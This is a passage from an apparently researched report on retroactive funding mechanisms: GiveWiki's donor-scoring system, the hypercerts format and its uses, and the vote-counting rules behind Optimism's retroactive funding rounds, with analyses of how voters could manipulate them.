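Drescher's certificates found too few buyers for any of these dangers to be tested. After months of outreach, Drescher had found only two interested funders, one of them Scott Alexander, and both lost most of their money when the Future Fund collapsed. Founders saw little point in drafting precise contracts without a strong promise of funding. Drescher estimated that the legal work to let accredited investors trade could cost more than $100,000 just for the US, and might still fail. By April 2023 the team had dropped certificates and kept the old ones only as an archive.

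The replacement was AI Safety Impact Markets, which the team renamed GiveWiki later that year. It kept the idea of rewarding foresight but paid in reputation. *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, the transcript of a 2023 talk by Drescher, explains that she wanted to help projects too small for large foundations to assess, particularly those needing less than $100,000. The system worked as follows:

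1. Donors recorded their gifts to a project. Each received a share of the credit, which was larger for bigger gifts and for earlier ones. Only the order of the gifts counted, so the first donor gained the same advantage whether the second came a day or a year later.
2. Evaluators scored the project after it had produced something they could judge.
3. The site multiplied each donor's share by the project's score and added up the results. A donor with 40% of the credit for a project scored at 200 would get 80 points.
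4. Projects rose in the rankings when donors with high scores supported them, and less experienced donors could follow those recommendations.

Evaluators were told to ask themselves how much they would pay for a finished piece of work to exist or, if it was harmful, to undo it. In principle, a donor could therefore lose points for backing a harmful project, while a certificate's owner can lose only the purchase price.

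At the time of the talk, the site listed 46 projects, and 38 donors with combined annual budgets of $391,000 had expressed interest in using it. *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI Safety Projects with GiveWiki* put the budgets of about 50 donors at $614,401, but estimated that an expert who joined could redirect "probably < 10%" of that. Only 14 users were trying to influence the recommendations. By December the budgets exceeded $700,000. Donors planned to give these sums anyway, and GiveWiki never held the money.

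*The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (2023) combined the records of 220 donors to 88 projects. It recommended FAR AI, which researches ways to make AI systems trustworthy; the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a policy group in Geneva; and the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano. The leading projects' scores were close together, with the top three at 212 or 213 and 22 projects between 186 and 213.

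The system had mostly reproduced the choices of large funders, although it was meant to reveal what scattered individuals knew. Only 36 donors had supplied their own records, and much of the other data came from public lists of grants. Drescher said the top three donors in the full ranking were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety, Open Philanthropy, and "the late Future Fund". The Fund's old grants were therefore still influencing recommendations a year after it collapsed.

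The evaluations were also thin. Drescher's team had recruited evaluators to score individual papers, events and videos, but only two of these received more than two reviews, so the team used scores for whole projects instead. AI Safety Events, which organizes gatherings for researchers, came second out of 21 but missed the list of top recommendations because too few of its donors had recorded their gifts.

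GiveWiki was supposed to be the first of three phases. The second would have introduced a play-money currency for successful donors, and the third would have turned that currency into something like carbon credits, which investors could sell for dollars. In early 2024 Drescher wrote that she had struggled to find anyone who wanted to use even the first version. Most of the grantmakers she knew had lost their funding in November 2022, others wanted to wait until the system was more mature, and many small donors could find good projects without help. She planned to keep the site running until grantmakers again had more money than they knew how to spend.

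GiveWiki asked donors to report gifts they had made on its advice, but no published total has been found, nor any sign that the second phase began. By mid-2026, Drescher listed GiveWiki among her previous projects and hoped to support AI safety through new organizations, research grants and retroactive funding.

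## Hypercerts and retroactive funding on a larger scale

Manifund and Drescher each built a marketplace. The researcher David Dalrymple wanted a common format for recording charitable work that any marketplace, prize or grantmaker could use. He called the records hypercerts and presented them on 4 March 2022 at Funding the Commons, an online conference about paying for public goods.

The Future Fund had launched four days earlier, but no source found for this report connects the launch to the conference. Protocol Labs, the company behind the file-sharing system IPFS, organized the conference. Protocol Labs Research's *Funding the Commons* (2022) shows that it was the second in a series that began in November 2021, before the Fund existed. Protocol Labs' own account of hypercerts, published in August 2022, lists Christiano, Buterin, Cotton-Barratt and Drescher among its sources and does not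 mention the Fund.

Holke Brammer, a research scientist at Protocol Labs, wrote that account. His example of retroactive funding came from ProjectTogether, a Berlin organization he had worked with. It diverted staff and money to help Ukrainian refugees in early 2022, and funders paid for the work afterwards. Brammer admitted that this was an emergency and that the payment only balanced an existing budget. A small team began building hypercerts on the Ethereum blockchain in late 2022. The work then moved to the new, independent Hypercerts Foundation, which Protocol Labs helped fund and Brammer now directs.

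### What a hypercert records

In its white paper, the Hypercerts Foundation (2023) defined a hypercert by six fields. As an illustration, suppose two researchers, Ana and Bo, write a paper on detecting deception in language models and publish the code with it. Their record might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Contributors | Ana and Bo |
| Scope of work | Paper on detecting deception, with its code |
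| Time of work | 1 January to 30 June 2025 |
| Scope of impact | All |
| Time of impact | 1 January 2025 onwards |
| Rights of the owners | Public display of support; retrospective rewards |

No field records how much good the paper did. The Foundation deliberately left that judgment to evaluators, because opinions about the work's value change while the facts about it stay the same.

Ana and Bo can sell a fraction of the hypercert, for example 20% to an investor. They can also split the record along any of its six fields. One hypercert might then cover the paper and another the code, so a funder of open-source software could buy only the one for the code. If the investor already owns 20%, Ana and Bo can split only their own 80%.

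Owners can also merge hypercerts. The Foundation gives the example of five hypercerts for five successive quarters of work on IPFS, which together make up the first IPFS release and are worth more as one. A funder who doesn't intend to resell a hypercert can retire it by sending it to an address from which nobody can move it.

An owner can separate a project's effect on carbon dioxide from its effect on wildlife, but cannot leave out the harm. If Ana and Bo's method also helped someone train a more deceptive model, they could not issue a hypercert for the benefits alone. This makes harm harder to hide, but it does not make anyone pay for it. The Foundation accepted Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's objection and advised against retrospective funding wherever significant harm is possible. That advice is hard to reconcile with its use of AI safety as an example of an area hypercerts could serve, since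 many AI safety projects carry this risk.

### Selling the same work twice

No two hypercerts may cover the same work and the same impact. Suppose Ana and Bo issue a second hypercert for all their joint research in the first half of 2025. It would include the paper, so they could sell the credit for it twice. To avoid this, they have to define the second hypercert as all of that research except the paper, which they can do with the format's "NOT" operator.

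Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, wanted software to enforce the rule. *Hypercerts* (davidad, 2022), a draft specification, would let contributors register a claim only if it didn't overlap with an existing one. But the Foundation's version lets people describe their work in their own words and register it on several blockchains. If one hypercert covers "IPFS" and another links to part of the IPFS code, a program may not detect the overlap. The Foundation therefore planned search tools that would show similar claims side by side, and relied on evaluators to report conflicts. It also hoped that each field would settle on standard terms. In practice, this is close to the auditing that Drescher's team had proposed, with the advantage of a shared database to search.

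### Open evaluation

The buyer of a plain certificate gets the founders' description and has to research the rest. The Foundation wanted anyone to be able to add an evaluation to the public record. In its example, a project that protects trees estimates that it has removed five tons of carbon dioxide, but an auditor finds that some of the trees are unhealthy and estimates four. Both estimates stay on the record, and others can challenge them. Evaluations refer to the underlying work, so they remain valid if the owners split or merge their hypercerts.

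Protocol Labs expected retroactive funding to produce franker evaluations than grants do, because a funder who is still deciding what to buy wants to know whether a project failed, while a foundation that paid in advance would rather not hear it, and neither would the people running the project.

However, someone has to evaluate the projects, and GiveWiki had struggled to get enough reviews. Funders also have to turn differing evaluations into a price. An open database could have stored the judges' disagreement over the journalism project in Manifund's 2023 trial, but the funder would still have had to decide what to pay.

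### The AI safety round that was only imagined

The Foundation's blog post *Funding for Impact, Not Intention* gives an example of how a funder could use hypercerts for AI safety. The funder sets aside $2 million and invites research teams and nonprofits to create hypercerts for papers or open-source software they have already produced. It spends 5% to 10% of the money ($100,000 to $200,000) on evaluation. Evaluators can assess any entry without the team's permission, and the funder then buys fractions of the best hypercerts.

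No record has been found of anyone running this round, or any other hypercerts round for AI safety. The Hypercerts Foundation's *Announcements* (2025), which runs to July 2025, lists rounds and pilots only for journalism, community events, software and nature. Even the imagined round was a prize for finished work, with no role for investors.

The first version of the software would have been little use to investors anyway, because early buyers could not have resold their hypercerts to retro funders. The Foundation said at launch that each hypercert could change hands only once, when it passed from a project to a supporter. The Foundation added a marketplace in 2024, but it has not mentioned any resales by early buyers to retro funders in its announcements.

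The funding rounds were small. In 2023 the organizers of ZuConnect, an event in Istanbul, collected 17 ether, Ethereum's currency, and distributed it through hypercerts to people who had contributed to the event. The next year, 35 projects building on hypercerts shared $60,000 in matching funds. According to Hypercerts, donors added just over $9,000. The organizers had planned for 10 to 15 projects and admitted that they had spread the money too thinly.

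The best-documented round took place in 2025 on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that adds money from a matching pool to small donations. It supported people restoring or protecting nature. Applicants had to supply evidence of what they had achieved over the previous year and a half and publish it as a hypercert. GainForest's *Ecocerts Development Update* gives the results:

- 29 projects took part.
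- 350 donors made 922 donations, worth $4,117 in total.
- The matching pool contained $20,000.

The average donor gave about $12, and the matching pool was almost five times as large as total donations. If the organizers paid out the whole pool, each project received about $830 on average. The organizers used an AI tool, DeepGov, to help evaluate the projects and divide the money. The round rewarded past work, but nobody had invested in that work in the hope of a payout. The hypercerts mainly served as documented project pages.

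### From tokens to shared records

In 2025 the Foundation rebuilt hypercerts on the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky. Projects now keep their records in accounts they can move between applications, and evaluators keep their assessments in their own accounts. In its year-end post, *December 2025*, the Foundation explained that it needed to publish evidence and evaluations somewhere that did not depend on any single application. Turning a record into a token that people can own and sell became optional.

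Current uses reflect this change. In a 2026 talk, the Hypercerts Foundation described a planned crowdfunding campaign by the group Ma Earth, with 100 land projects and $500,000 in matching funds. Protocol Labs saves applications for its research grants as hypercerts, although these are ordinary grants for future work. In a San Francisco experiment, participants answered interview questions to create AI agents, which then discussed how to divide $5,000 among proposals. The Foundation considered the results comparable to what the participants would have decided themselves.

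All of these uses need a reliable record of who did what, and none of them needs an investor. Sharing evidence was part of Dalrymple's plan from the start, and it may well save charities from filling in the same form for every funder. But hypercerts have so far done very little to bring in money from investors.

### Optimism's votes

Protocol Labs gave an example of a credible promise to buy impact: a hypothetical funder who committed $5 million every six months for ten years, or $100 million in all. Optimism, whose retroactive funding plan Buterin had helped to write, spent over $100 million in four rounds and reserved another $1.3 billion for later, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025).

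Optimism funded projects retroactively without using certificates. Projects submitted evidence of what they had done for Optimism and Ethereum, and selected voters called badgeholders, who had equal voting power, divided the money among the projects. In the fourth-round data that Briman and colleagues used, 108 badgeholders distributed 8 million OP, Optimism's own currency, among 229 projects.

Optimism kept changing how it counted votes. In the first round it added up the square roots of the amounts that voters assigned to each project, which limits the influence of a few enthusiasts. It used averages in the second round and versions of the median in the next two.

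Briman and colleagues showed that under each of these rules, a voter could gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose votes are averaged, and one voter wants to split the money 75–25 between two projects while another wants to give everything to the second. If both vote honestly, the first project gets 37.5%. If the first voter pretends to want 100–0, it gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% the voter wanted.

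*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study partly funded by the Optimism Foundation, examines how voters could collude. Under the square-root rule, a voter who gives 100 tokens to a favorite project adds 10 to its score. If two voters with different favorites each split their 100 tokens evenly between both projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1, so both voters increase their influence by 41%.

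The median has a different weakness, which is that a single vote can change it drastically. If a project receives four votes of 100 and four of zero, its mean and median are both 50. One more vote of zero lowers the mean to 44.4 and the median to zero. Counting only nonzero votes doesn't solve this, because an opponent can give the project a tiny amount instead.

The two teams recommended different rules. Yu and colleagues preferred the square-root rule, with voters changed regularly to give them less chance to trade favors. In 10,000 simulated rounds, coordinated attacks by projects scored about 0.25 for distortion under that rule and more than 9,000 under the mean and median. The comparison looks unfair, though, because the formulas for the square-root rule keep the real preferences of voters outside the attack, while the formulas for the other two replace those voters' votes with tiny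 ones. The simulations also left out the minimums and caps that Optimism had added to the median.

Briman and colleagues favored a rule that adds artificial votes to the real ones and takes the median for each project. It adjusts the artificial votes until the medians add up to the budget. With more than two projects, nobody can gain by lying if voters only want the result to be as close as possible to their own ballots. In their simulations this rule was the hardest to manipulate, but its advantage in fairness and accuracy over the medians Optimism had used was often not statistically significant.

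Their accuracy test also provides little evidence about real impact. The researchers generated artificial ballots from a common starting point and measured how closely each rule recovered that starting point. If badgeholders all overrated the same famous project, a rule that reproduced their error would score well. Neither team reported finding actual vote manipulation by badgeholders.

Optimism showed that a retro funder can judge hundreds of finished projects and pay for them on a large scale. It did not test whether investors can pick them in advance, because nobody could buy a share in the projects. In *The Retroactive Funding Landscape*, Drescher (2023) classed Optimism's program as simply rewarding people, and pointed out that a for-profit company could do the same. Optimism was paying for tools and services that made its own network more useful, whereas a foundation that rewards AI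 safety research gets no comparable benefit.

Even Optimism eventually paused its retroactive funding. In its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, Optimism's Budget Board recommended cutting the maximum from 16 million OP to 5 million, partly because the program had not yet been shown to work over the long run. The *Guide to Season 9* announced that the Optimism Foundation was pausing the program because letting the community allocate money no longer suited its business strategy. *Governance Review #81* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported the pause in January. Optimism later paused the Citizens' House, the body to which the badgeholders belonged, and one reply to *Governance Update #12* mentions falling participation as a reason.

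Protocol Labs had considered it crucial for retroactive funders to convince people that they would pay in future. Optimism had completed four rounds and held $1.3 billion in reserve, a stronger signal of future payment than any buyer of impact certificates has given. A founder who trusted that signal and began a two-year project in 2024 could have finished it after the payments stopped.
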